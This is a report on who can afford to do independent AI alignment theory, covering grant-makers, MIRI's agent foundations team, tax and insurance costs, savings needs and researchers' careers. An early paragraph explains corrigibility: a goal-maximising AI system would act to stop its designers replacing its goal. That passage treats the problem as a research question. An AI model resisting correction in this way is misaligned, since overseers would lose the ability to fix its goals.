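# Who can afford to be an independent alignment theorist: how money and stage of life affect who does the work

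## What is an independent alignment theorist, and who pays for the work?

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make advanced AI systems pursue intended goals, as distinct from experiments on existing models. One branch, agent foundations, studies what goals, trust, belief and decision are for an idealised agent. An independent alignment theorist is self-employed, sets their own agenda, and usually lives on grants, savings or other income. Grants that last a year or less have supported much of the field's theory. Such grants may suit a 24-year-old with no dependants better than a 40-year-old mathematician with a mortgage and two children, and if so, they affect who does alignment theory.

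Corrigibility is a typical problem in agent foundations. Suppose an AI system chooses whatever action maximizes the expected value of some quantity U, and its designers discover that U was a mistake and want to replace it with V. A future in which the system pursues V scores lower on U than one in which it keeps pursuing U, so the highest-scoring action is to prevent the replacement. The obvious fix, a bonus for accepting the change, creates problems at any size. If the bonus is too small, the system still prevents the replacement. If it is too large, the system scores best by provoking its designers into an unnecessary change. If it exactly cancels the loss, the system is indifferent and gains nothing by maintaining the mechanism for correcting it. A theorist looks for goals that avoid all of these failures and tries to prove that they do. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Max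 Harms (2026) awarded $14,000 to the researcher Rubi Hudson for a paper that constructs goals of this kind. Harms thought it was perhaps the clearest recent advance on the problem, though not a huge leap.

Some of the work is closer to philosophy. In *TsviBT's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the discussion site LessWrong, TsviBT (2024) argues that any highly capable mind must have a source of new knowledge, and that such a source involves deep change. On this view, the field has misunderstood "reflective stability", roughly the question of what in a mind survives the changes it makes to itself, because researchers tend to treat it as a matter of guarantees or ideal rationality.

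Work like this needs no laboratory and little computing power. The main cost is the theorist's rent and food. A stipend-level grant can cover one person's living costs for a few months to a year, but it lacks the benefits an employer normally provides, such as sick pay, a pension, parental leave and (in the United States) health insurance. Larger sums are available for alignment research, but much of that money goes through institutions. The Alignment Project, a programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, has £27 million to give. According to the institute, the programme's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and selected 60 grantees.

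### Who has paid

The best-known place for an individual to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 and was part of EA Funds, a grant-making project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. That average is only a rough guide to what a theorist received, because the fund also supported organisations and work on long-term risks other than AI.

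The fund's average grant has varied between reports. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists $982,469 for 18 grantees, or about $55,000 each. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the sixteen months from January 2022, when the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, or about $37,000 each. Those months account for roughly two-fifths of all the grants the fund ever made. The managers accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50% excluding those they turned down on a first look. Of the 327 grantees, 52 asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant. Their grants were smaller than average, at about $27,000, so a count based on public records will miss some of the people with the least money.

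The Survival and Flourishing Fund works on a larger scale, backed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. A small group of "recommenders" judges the applications, with six in the round described for the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). For each application, every recommender specifies how much good an extra dollar would do at each grant size. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and allocates money according to those figures, and the funders decide how much weight each recommender gets. Some of Tallinn's money reached individuals through the Long-Term Future Fund, which received $675,000 from him via the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, as Bergal and colleagues noted.

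Manifund is a website that gives chosen people, its "regrantors", a budget to hand out on their own judgement. One regrantor's opinion can be enough to fund a project. According to Manifund's listing, Joel Becker alone supplied the whole $150,000 that Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, had raised. Private donors can act just as quickly. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, reported in *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) that he had given about $460,000 that year, including $100,000 of Manifund's money. One gift of $100,000, more than twice the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, went to a researcher named Sahil for a programme called "live theory". Ngo had found their conversations "extremely generative" but was still unsure whether Sahil's plans would work. He could make the gift that year because he had sold some OpenAI shares for the first time.

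### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

Until 2024, theorists could also do this work on a salary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, focused on agent foundations from 2013 and employed a team of researchers to work on it. MIRI (2024) reported that it began to pull back from alignment research in late 2020 and turned towards public communication and governance in 2023. The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers.

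The reason was that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two senior figures who had set up and sponsored the team, had come to doubt that its work would produce results in the time available. MIRI was not short of cash. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in an average year, and it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for two years. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separate group under fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and administers money for people who have no charity of their own, but they decided against both.

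After the departure, experienced theorists had to seek funding alongside newcomers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote of having been out of a job for a little over a month, with no funding secured. Since January, Demski had spent much of the time meant for research first on the decision at MIRI and then on applying for grants and jobs. In the comments on MIRI's announcement, one reader asked how the researchers were going to eat. Another, who was advising the team, expected an umbrella organisation to host them as individuals for the time being, since they had not yet settled on a leadership structure or a shared agenda. Without the MIRI salaries, this branch of the field relied more on small funders and private donors.

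### The funders in 2026

In August 2026 the best known of those funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, announced that it was closing. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other grant-makers had entered the field since 2017, and the fund's managers, most of them part-time, had other work that they thought more valuable. Parikh also described a legal difficulty with some kinds of grants, including those to individuals, which took a disproportionate amount of the Centre for Effective Altruism's time and exposed it to disproportionate risk. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

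That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, also part of EA Funds but with a full-time team. Individuals can apply at any time without an introduction, and grants will typically be below $150,000. The fund's stated purpose is to help start new organisations, because EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of programmes for finding and developing people but too few organisations to employ them. A theorist who wants to work alone for ten years is eligible but doesn't fit that purpose well. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of its predecessor's average size. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report, including figures on how fast the fund makes decisions, before the end of 2026. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December.

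Most of the old fund's balance went to Lightcone Commons, a platform where many donors share one pool of applications. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, launched it from Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, donors choose which evaluators to follow, and donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. No donor or evaluator can block another's grant, so an applicant with unusual ideas needs only one backer with money to direct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, described the platform as a complement to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, on which Mowshowitz has served four times.

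Individuals can apply to Lightcone Commons directly. Its staff decide whether a person's work legally counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship. Some of the donors can make only charitable grants, so they can't fund work that doesn't qualify. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warned in November 2026 that sending money to Russia or India was close to impossible. A reader in India had suggested a contract for research services instead of a charitable grant, and Habryka agreed that this might be easier and promised to look into it.

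Applications for the first round closed on 23 August. Recommendations were due on 23 October and payment within a month after that, so a successful applicant could wait three months from the deadline for money. According to the announcement, anyone who applied a day late would not get an answer until January 2027. Habryka expects later rounds to take about two months, and hopes to give most successful applicants part of their money within a week or two through "direct grantors", people with a budget they can spend immediately. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them.

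These funders draw on fewer separate sources of money than the list of names suggests. Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he also gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. Donors tentatively put roughly $24 million towards the first round of Lightcone Commons, of which Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, offered about $5 million more. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that both fortunes depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If he is right, a fall in AI share prices could reduce what several of an independent theorist's possible funders can give at the same time.

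### Who tries, who is funded, who stays

In this report, a selection effect is a difference between the people who do alignment theory and the people who could have done it. It can arise at three stages: some people try to do the work, funders support some of those who try, and some of those with grants carry on while the rest leave for other jobs. The share of any group that ends up in the field is the product of its rates at the three stages.

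A hypothetical example shows why applying for a grant, being accepted and staying in the work need to be considered separately. Take two groups of 1,000 equally able mathematicians, the first without children and the second with. Suppose that 10% of the first group and 5% of the second apply for a grant, that a fund accepts half the applicants from each, and that 80% of the first group's grantees but 60% of the second's are still at work three years later. The field then has 40 people from the first group and 15 from the second, though the fund treated both groups identically and an audit of its decisions would find nothing wrong. If only the most confident or best-supported parents apply, a fund may even accept parents more often than other applicants while they remain scarce in the field. The 37.4% that Bergal and colleagues reported covers only the acceptance stage, so it doesn't show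 how many people considered applying and took a job instead.

Funding can filter out applicants without anyone intending it. At the first stage, EA Funds concedes that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job, since "people need to eat and keep the lights on". This is the funder's impression, not a count, but it had no reason to exaggerate the fault. At the second stage, Parikh describes legal trouble with grants to individuals and other unusual recipients. "I found myself shaping what I was willing to consider" around the host charity's constraints, Parikh wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement. Parikh thought it reasonable for the charity to manage its legal risk, but this still made some grants harder to get. Parikh did not say how many applicants lost out, or whether any were theorists.

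Prizes meant for lesser-known researchers are still likely to favour those who can already support themselves. Harms runs a small fund for work on corrigibility and gave out $75,000 in two rounds in 2026 to about two dozen researchers, an average of some $3,000 each. Harms deliberately passed over well-known contributors such as Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in favour of people who had not yet "made it". But a prize for existing work is paid only after the work is done, so researchers first need a salary, an earlier grant or enough runway, meaning the number of months a household can live on its savings without new income.

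## How far does a short grant go in different households?

In *Grantees: how do you structure your finances and career?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jackson Wagner asked whether a $50,000 grant is better or worse than $50,000 in ordinary wages. Wagner suspected that new graduates could ignore the difference, but that someone in mid-career with a family could not. Most of the Americans who answered thought the wages were worth more, and one grantee called grant income "considerably worse" even before counting an employer's benefits.

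How far a short grant goes depends on the household. A twelve-month grant of $60,000 is a fair example, because it is more than the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant and well within the typical range that EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives for that fund's successor.

### What remains of $60,000

Most of a research grant to an individual in the United States is taxable. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants*, a fellowship is exempt from income tax only if the recipient is studying for a degree and spends the money on tuition, fees or required course materials. Money for rent and food counts as income.

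A grant may also be subject to self-employment tax. Gettysburg College's *Scholarships and fellowships taxation guide* ties this tax to pay for work as an independent contractor, so a grant that requires no services in return might avoid it. But EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* says that many countries treat a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main source of money. The figures below assume that the tax applies.

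American employees and their employers split the contributions for Social Security (the state pension and disability scheme) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). Self-employed people pay both shares, a total of 15.3% according to the IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)*. Credit Karma's *What is self employment tax* explains that the tax applies to 92.35% of earnings, so a grantee owes $8,478 on a $60,000 grant. The grantee can subtract half of that before working out income tax, along with a standard deduction that the IRS (2025) set at $16,100 for a single person in 2026. Federal income tax on the remainder is $4,511.

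Health insurance is the next large cost. *Average Monthly Marketplace Premiums by Metal Tier*, from the health-policy research group KFF, puts the average 2026 premium for the "benchmark" plan, which determines federal subsidies, at $625 a month. Someone with an income between three and four times the poverty line has to pay 9.96% of that income towards the plan, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Rev. Proc. 2025-25*, and the subsidy covers the rest. The single grantee would pay about $5,550 a year.

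| Single American with a $60,000 grant, 2026 | Cost | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment tax | $8,478 | $51,522 |
| Federal income tax | $4,511 | $47,011 |
| Health insurance, after subsidy | $5,554 | $41,457 |
| Retirement saving, full IRA contribution | $7,500 | $33,957 |
| Tax preparation | $610 | $33,347 |

Further deductions for health insurance and business income could save up to about $2,000, though state taxes could cancel that out. The retirement line is optional, and a 24-year-old may well skip it. It uses the 2026 contribution limit for an individual retirement account, which the IRS announced in November 2025. Employees with a workplace plan can contribute up to $24,500, and their employers often contribute too.

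Accounting matters less than people fear. The National Taxpayers Union's *Individual income tax compliance burdens ease for the new filing season* quotes official estimates of 21 hours and $610 for a return that includes business income, compared with 8 hours and $160 for one that doesn't. The business figures are averages across all sorts of small firms, so a theorist with one grant and few expenses may need less.

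A single person would be equally well off on a salary of about $50,000 with health insurance fully paid by the employer. That figure leaves out paid leave, sick pay and any pension contribution. It also leaves out unemployment insurance, which American employees have and contractors normally lack, as one reply to Wagner noted. Another reply said that a $50,000 salary may cost an organisation $75,000 or more, so a funder that hires nobody could afford to give the larger sum as a grant. A grantee without dependants might even prefer the grant, since they could skip life insurance and keep the cash.

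Europe differs from the US mainly because of health care. In the UK, at rates in force since April 2024, a self-employed person outside Scotland pays no income tax on the first £12,570, then 20% tax and 6% National Insurance up to £50,270. A £45,000 grant, roughly the same size as the American one, would leave about £36,600, or 81%. The American keeps 78% after the two federal taxes but only 69% after health insurance, which a UK resident doesn't need for ordinary care. Some countries tax grants even less. According to a Swedish reply to Wagner, a research stipend there can be tax-free if the funder pays it as a lump sum, and a grantee in Brazil got similar advice from a tax lawyer.

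### Costs that fall harder on some people

American health insurance gets much more expensive with age, and since 2026 the subsidy has been cut off above four times the poverty line, a little under $65,000 for someone living alone. KFF's *How Will the Loss of Enhanced Premium Tax Credits Affect Older Adults?* gives an average full price of $15,914 a year for a 60-year-old on the benchmark plan. That person pays about $6,200 with an income just below the cutoff and the full price just above it, so one more dollar of income can cost nearly $10,000. At the average price across all ages, crossing the cutoff costs closer to $1,300.

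Grant income arrives unevenly, so it is easy to cross that line by accident. Someone who earns $40,000 in a job until June and receives a $60,000 grant in August can have too much income for a subsidy that year and almost no income the next. From 2026 they must also repay in full any advance subsidy they did not qualify for, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Analysis of IRS Fact Sheet 2025-10* (2025). One grantee who answered Wagner once received 26 months of pay in a single calendar year. The grantee avoided what would otherwise have been "a catastrophe" through accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period in which a person earns it.

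Many people have responded to the higher prices by buying worse cover or going without. KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026) reports that sign-ups fell by 44% among people with incomes between four and five times the poverty line. The average deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer covers most costs, rose to $3,786. A grantee needs that much in reserve on top of ordinary living expenses.

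Young Americans can stay on a parent's health plan until they turn 26, which removes the third line of the table. Someone who hopes to have a baby may want short-term disability insurance, which can replace income for one to six months around a birth. Most policies cover pregnancy only if the holder bought them before it began, and many don't cover it during the policy's first nine or twelve months. A person on a one-year grant would have to buy the insurance near the start of the grant or before it arrives.

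Childcare can outweigh all of these. At an illustrative $1,200 a month, one nursery place costs $14,400 a year, nearly a third of what a grantee has left after federal taxes. The expense continues through the unpaid months, because a parent who gives up the place may not get it back, and because it is hard to write a good grant application while looking after a two-year-old.

### How much does a household need in the bank?

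A household has to cover the months before the first grant and the funding gap before the next one. If E is monthly spending that other income doesn't cover, u is the number of unpaid months before the first grant, and g is the number between that grant and the next, the savings it needs are

B = E × (u + g).

Take u = 6 and g = 4. Six months allows time to write something to show funders, apply and wait for a decision. Individuals have had long waits in the past. After a pause in grant-making, EA Funds gave registered charities priority and asked everyone else to allow extra time, according to its *Evaluation Process Update*. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant reported hearing nothing for about four months despite sending two emails. The fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar because it was unsure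 of its income.

The three households below each receive a $60,000 grant. The spending figures are illustrative, and E here includes health insurance. The last two columns show whether the grant lasts the intended twelve months, which the formula leaves out.

| Household | E | B | Grant after federal tax | Savings needed, counting the funded year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single person | $2,000 | $20,000 | $47,000 | $12,000 |
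| Parent whose partner earns | $3,500 | $35,000 | $45,000 | $32,000 |
| Sole earner with two children | $7,000 | $70,000 | $52,000 | $102,000 |

The single person spends $24,000 in the funded year and can save $23,000, more than enough for the four-month gap, so they need prior savings only for the six months at the start. The parent with an earning partner roughly breaks even during the grant, assuming the couple's joint income falls in the 12% tax band. The sole earner spends $84,000 in the funded year and receives about $52,000, if tax credits for the children cancel the income tax, so the family falls about $32,000 short even while funded. Shortening the funding gap would therefore solve only part of their problem.

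Official data support the figure for the family better than the one for the single person. In FRED's *Expenditures* series, which comes from the government's household survey, households of two or more people with one earner spent an average of $79,360 in 2024, or $6,613 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026) puts the average for all American households at $81,905 in 2025, or about $6,825 a month. The parent's $3,500 a month is about half of that, so it fits a couple in which the partner's pay covers the other half.

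But $2,000 a month is very low. According to FRED, single people with a job spent $56,652 in 2024. That included $7,166 for personal insurance and pensions, much of which stops when the pay does. Their other spending came to about $4,100 a month, roughly twice the figure in the illustration. Even the poorest fifth of households, which includes many retired people, spent $37,935 in 2025, or about $3,160 a month. At $4,100 a month, a single person needs around $44,000 in savings to get through the same 22 months.

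Being single doesn't by itself make a grant affordable. It helps to be able to live on half of what single people normally spend, which is much easier for someone who can rent a room in a shared house, move back in with their parents for six months or put off buying a car. A family with two children has fewer costs it can cut at short notice.

### What happens if the grant isn't renewed?

The formula allows for one gap that ends on time. People who replied to Wagner disagreed about how safe that is. One grantee argued that winning a grant this year is strong evidence of being able to win one next year, since the person will have more experience and better connections. Another person thought this was overstated for a first grant, because funders often pay someone to find out whether they suit the work, and a grant can be worth making even if there is only a 20% chance that the person turns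 out to be outstanding. On that view, many first grants would not be followed by a second.

The grantee also thought a general fall in funding was "unlikely for major EA cause areas in the near future". Wagner had mentioned the FTX Future Fund in the question as a possible source of grants. That fund ended in November 2022 when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed.

Suppose each attempt to get the next grant takes four months and succeeds with probability p, and a researcher who fails tries again. A household with savings of exactly B runs out of money with probability 1 − p. To be at least 90% sure of lasting until the next grant, it needs enough savings to cover n attempts, where n is the smallest whole number for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.9.

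| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of five successes in a row | Attempts to save for | Single person | Parent, partner earns | Sole earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 1 | $20,000 | $35,000 | $70,000 |
| 70% | 17% | 2 | $28,000 | $49,000 | $98,000 |
| 50% | 3% | 4 | $44,000 | $77,000 | $154,000 |

These sums use the simple formula, which leaves out the sole earner's loss during the funded year. When the chance of success drops from 90% to 50%, the single person needs another $24,000 and the sole earner another $84,000. In practice, a researcher can shorten the wait by applying to several funders at once. But the results are not independent, because different funders may reject an applicant for the same weakness, and several funders depend on the same few donors.

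The second column matters for anyone planning a career rather than a single year of work. Even if each renewal had a 90% chance of approval, about four in ten researchers would be refused at least once in five renewals.

### Cash, risk and better-paid jobs

Someone might turn down a stipend-level grant because they can't afford the wait, because they can afford it but don't want to take the risk, or because they have a much better offer. These obstacles keep out different people.

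Lack of cash stops some people even when the grant is a good deal for them. Consider someone who has just finished a PhD, has $5,000 in the bank and spends $2,000 a month. Over the full 22 months, the grant would more than cover their spending, with $47,000 coming in and $44,000 going out. But they run out of money in the third month. Economists call it a liquidity constraint when a person has to pass up a worthwhile option because they lack the cash or credit to wait for it to pay. A loan would solve the problem, but few banks would lend against a grant application. This affects people without savings, an earning partner or parents who can help, and many of those affected are young and childless. How well savings predict who tries is a separate, empirical question.

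Dislike of risk affects people who do have savings. Suppose the single person and the sole earner each have $80,000 to spare and a 50% chance of going eight extra months without pay. Those months would use up $16,000 of the single person's savings, or a fifth, and $56,000 of the sole earner's, or seven-tenths.

A common way to model caution is to assume that people care about proportional changes in wealth, so that going from $80,000 to $40,000 hurts as much as going from $40,000 to $20,000. (Formally, utility is the logarithm of wealth.) On that assumption, the single person would pay about $450 above the expected loss to avoid the gamble, and the sole earner about $8,200. The sole earner would therefore pay about eighteen times as much to avoid the uncertainty, though the sum at stake is only three and a half times as large. So a parent with a healthy bank balance can reasonably refuse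 a grant that a colleague with the same balance and temperament accepts.

Opportunity cost is the income and security a person gives up by taking the grant instead of their best other job. It has little to do with savings or children. A childless engineer with $200,000 in the bank and a $180,000 salary can easily wait six months for a decision and cope with a refusal, but would still give up about $130,000 a year, because the grant is worth about as much as a $50,000 salary. For a part-time lecturer who earns $45,000 without benefits, the same grant is a small raise. A mathematician's loss depends on whether their best other job is more like the engineer's or the lecturer's.

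The obstacles can offset each other. A parent of two told Wagner that they had felt "lots of fear" about living on a grant, then decided that the fear was irrational. Recruiters wrote often, and the parent was more than 90% confident of finding a full-time job within a week or two of a grant running out. Someone in that much demand takes little risk by living on a grant, but gives up a lot of pay. A specialist whose skills are in low demand gives up less pay but has more to fear when the grant ends. So a field made up of grant-holders need not consist only of the rich, and could also include many people with low living costs and modest job prospects.

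### Why the city matters

In San Francisco, $47,000 after tax is poor pay. A single person there who spends $4,500 a month (an illustrative figure) ends the funded year $7,000 short, and might otherwise have earned a technology company's salary. Someone who spends $1,800 a month in a cheap city ends the year with $25,400 left, enough for another fourteen months. The grant may also be more than they could earn locally.

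National statistics show a smaller version of this. Average household spending was $91,079 in the western states and $69,373 in the South, a difference of 31%, according to figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in December 2025. Part of that difference reflects higher incomes in the West, not higher prices, and regional averages hide the contrast between an expensive city and the towns around it. Some bills are also higher in cheaper states. The average benchmark health plan costs $645 a month in Alabama and $570 in California, according to KFF.

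Theorists who live far from the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field's money and many of its people are, can miss out on contacts. Some funding decisions grow out of personal acquaintance, as Richard Ngo's gift to Sahil did. A newcomer in a distant city has fewer chances to get to know a funder, to hear that a donor is looking for projects, or to have a colleague find an error in a proof before a funder does.

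The savings formula gives a rough idea of how much those contacts would have to help. To cover ten unpaid months, the person in San Francisco needs $45,000 and the one in the cheap city needs $18,000. The second person could live on $45,000 for 25 months. If contacts only shorten the wait, they would have to shorten it by 15 months to make up for the higher rent, which seems unlikely. But if funders won't take an unknown person seriously without contacts, cheap rent can't make up for not having them.

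Moving is also easier for some people than for others. A single renter can spend three months in Berkeley meeting people and then work for two years somewhere inexpensive. A parent with a working partner and children in school usually has to make the grant last where the family already lives.

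## How have independent theorists supported themselves?

Independent alignment theorists have lived on grants, part-time jobs, university stipends, savings and small donations, often several at once. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant reports are the fullest public record of their income, and usually list each grant's recipient, purpose, amount and date. A few researchers have also written about their own careers.

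### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid

The April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues lists at least 13 grants to named individuals that had a stated length and were mainly for theoretical or conceptual work.

| Researcher | Amount | Months | Per month | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $180,000 | 12 | $15,000 | Natural abstractions |
| Nicky Pochinkov | $50,000 | 6 | $8,333 | Theory of how trained models work |
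| David Udell | $100,000 | 12 | $8,333 | Conceptual research and explanation |
| Matt MacDermott | $24,000 | 3 | $8,000 | Agent foundations |
| Andrey Tumas | $30,000 | 4 | $7,500 | Theory of interpreting AI systems |
| Jeremy Gillen | $40,000 | 6 | $6,667 | Alignment of systems that learn by planning |
| Tamsin Leake | $30,000 | 6 | $5,000 | Formal alignment, agent foundations |
| Brian Porter | $60,000 | 12 | $5,000 | Move from academic philosophy to alignment |
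| Matthias Georg Mayer | $24,000 | 6 | $4,000 | Finding concepts in computational systems |
| Johannes C. Mayer | $24,000 | 6 | $4,000 | Defining goals and abilities formally |
| Alfred Harwood | $11,000 | 6 | $1,833 | Decision theory |
| Zhengbo Xiang | $30,000 | 18 | $1,667 | Corrigibility |
| Iván Godoy | $6,000 | 6 | $1,000 | Study, agent foundations |

The median grant paid $5,000 a month, the same rate as the $60,000 grant in the household examples above. But only four of the 13 grants lasted a year or more. Seven lasted six months and two were shorter, so the median total was $30,000. Which grants count as theory is partly a matter of judgement. Adding six borderline projects, including a $220,000 award to Alexander Turner for a year of theory and experiments, raises the median to about $6,700 a month.

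Before tax, five of the 13 received more than the $7,000 a month that the sole earner with two children spends in those examples. The comparison is a little unfair because the examples use American prices and some grantees lived in cheaper places. Godoy, for example, planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires.

The fund's method of setting pay helps explain why Wentworth received fifteen times as much per month as Godoy. In the same report, Parikh wrote that a fund manager usually estimated what the applicant could earn for similar industry work where they planned to live, and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. The fund paid the requested amount if the two figures were close. Otherwise the manager considered changing it, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. An applicant who asked for little because of cheap rent or modest expectations could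 therefore receive very little.

By the 70% rule, $60,000 a year corresponds to an industry salary of about $86,000. Parikh thought some of the fund's grantees could earn more than $400,000 at AI companies. Seventy percent of $400,000 is $280,000, well above even Wentworth's grant. Either the managers had much lower salaries in mind for most theorists, or the theorists asked for less than the rule allowed.

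In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader asked why the fund used industry pay rather than academic pay as its benchmark. One answer was that professors are partly rewarded with prestige and tenure, while the fund could offer only money. In the report itself, Habryka said he thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. The earlier estimate that a $60,000 grant is worth about as much as a $50,000 salary implies a 20% difference, the bottom of that range.

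Vanessa Kosoy had one of the more secure arrangements. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), she received $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment, based on the theory of machine learning. In April 2023 the fund gave her another $100,000, which covered half her pay for two years. MIRI covered the other half, so her full pay was about $100,000 a year. The 2023 grant lasted longer than any in the table.

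Adam Shimi finished a PhD in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and wanted a job at an organisation, but had trouble finding one during the pandemic. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes a $60,000 grant to support him for a year of independent research while he looked. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the grant, usually set a high bar for long periods of independent work because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi's research experience helped his case, as did about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports that Shimi was short of money by the end of the year, and that the fund, which liked his work, gave him another $17,355, or 29% of the original grant.

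### How reliably did the money continue?

Wentworth has the best-documented series of grant renewals. He studies the "natural abstraction hypothesis", the idea that the concepts people use are natural enough features of the world that a trained AI system would arrive at similar ones. The fund awarded him $35,000 in early 2021, recommended him to a private funder for $50,000 later that year, and awarded him $180,000 in September 2022 and $200,000 in January 2024. The last two grants were each for a year but were decided sixteen months apart, so he may have had a funding gap of up to four months, had other income, or started the first of the two late.

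Hubinger, a guest manager at the fund in early 2021, supported the $35,000 grant by arguing that researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure", so that they could work on ideas that others did not find exciting. Unlike a tenured professor, who has a salary until retirement, Wentworth had to apply again within months.

By July 2021, the fund had also supported Joe Collman three times in under two years, most recently with $35,000. His work included finding a new problem in AI safety via debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. Gleave thought the ideas were promising but was uneasy about how little finished work the funding had produced. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt but warned, in the July 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues, that he would put more weight on concrete output next time. That condition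 is awkward for a theorist, because two years of honest work on a hard problem may produce only a list of approaches that fail.

Even regular grants could leave a researcher unpaid for weeks. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of support for Logan Smith at $40,000 every six months. Smith's best-known results are experimental, so this is a comparison and not a case of theory funding. The fund decided on the first two of those six-month grants eight months apart, in January and September 2022. It did occasionally cover living expenses during a wait. In March 2023, it gave an anonymous applicant $12,000 for the two months before a job at a think tank, though a theorist waiting for another grant would have no such job lined up.

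Money became harder to get after that. Between May 2023 and March 2024 the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%), about half its rate over the previous sixteen months. That rate covers both new applicants and people seeking renewals, so it can't be used as the chance of renewal in the savings calculations above. Applicants with strong records probably did much better. Still, a theorist who had planned around 2022 conditions would have faced a considerably higher risk of rejection the next time they applied.

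### Four people's routes

Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, spent the next year trying several things before he settled on alignment, and got his first grant in late 2019. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) gives his age as 29 and his expected income that year as about $90,000. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually had a decision in about a month. The two awards from 2021 total $85,000, so they could account for nearly all of that income.

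A newcomer would find the year before Wentworth's first grant the hardest part to copy. It was twice as long as the six months allowed in the savings formula. A single person would have needed $24,000 for that year at $2,000 a month, or about $49,000 with ordinary American spending. Wentworth doesn't say what he lived on. He thought that someone with his background who knew from the start that they wanted to do alignment would need only a few months. But he had been writing on LessWrong and researching agency before he resigned, and although he never went to graduate school, his undergraduate courses looked "an awful lot like a PhD program".

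Steven Byrnes worked on alignment as a hobby, alongside a full-time job and children, until he had funding. In a comment that Wentworth added to his guide, Byrnes reassured readers who would never announce that they were aiming for a major contribution. He wrote that he was like that too, and that they shouldn't let Wentworth scare them off.

Keeping a salary removes the first term from the savings formula, the money needed to live on before the first grant. A sole earner who spends $7,000 a month no longer needs $42,000 to cover six months of waiting, only enough for any gap after the grant. But the work takes longer. Someone who can find eight hours a week in the evenings needs a year to do what a full-time researcher does in about ten weeks, and has to do it when tired. Byrnes got in this way as a parent, so it is possible, but we don't know how many other parents tried it and gave up,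 or never started because they didn't have the time.

Richard Möhn tried for four years to work in AI alignment and stopped in March 2020, as he explained in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He spent a year as a research student in Kagoshima, Japan, and then supported himself with part-time work while applying for jobs in the field. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn budgeted $5,000 a month, which he thought would sound like a lot to a student and not much to a software developer. It had to cover social insurance, the time he spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without funding.

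Then the Long-Term Future Fund and another small funder both turned him down. A research camp in Toronto had accepted him and picked his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May. He knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely. Moving to a city with more researchers might have helped, but he didn't want to move, for family reasons.

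Möhn blamed himself for weak results, too few relationships with researchers, and gaps in his mathematics and machine learning, since he had stopped at a bachelor's degree. He had also moved between topics instead of building up experience in one. He found software more satisfying than research because he could tell when a program worked. Much of his alignment work was programming experiments based on theoretical proposals, so he was not a typical theorist. He doesn't describe himself as a parent or partner whom the grant system drove out, though money and location clearly made things harder. A two-year grant might only have postponed his decision to leave. He kept some ties to the field, coordinating applications for a later edition of the camp from October 2020.

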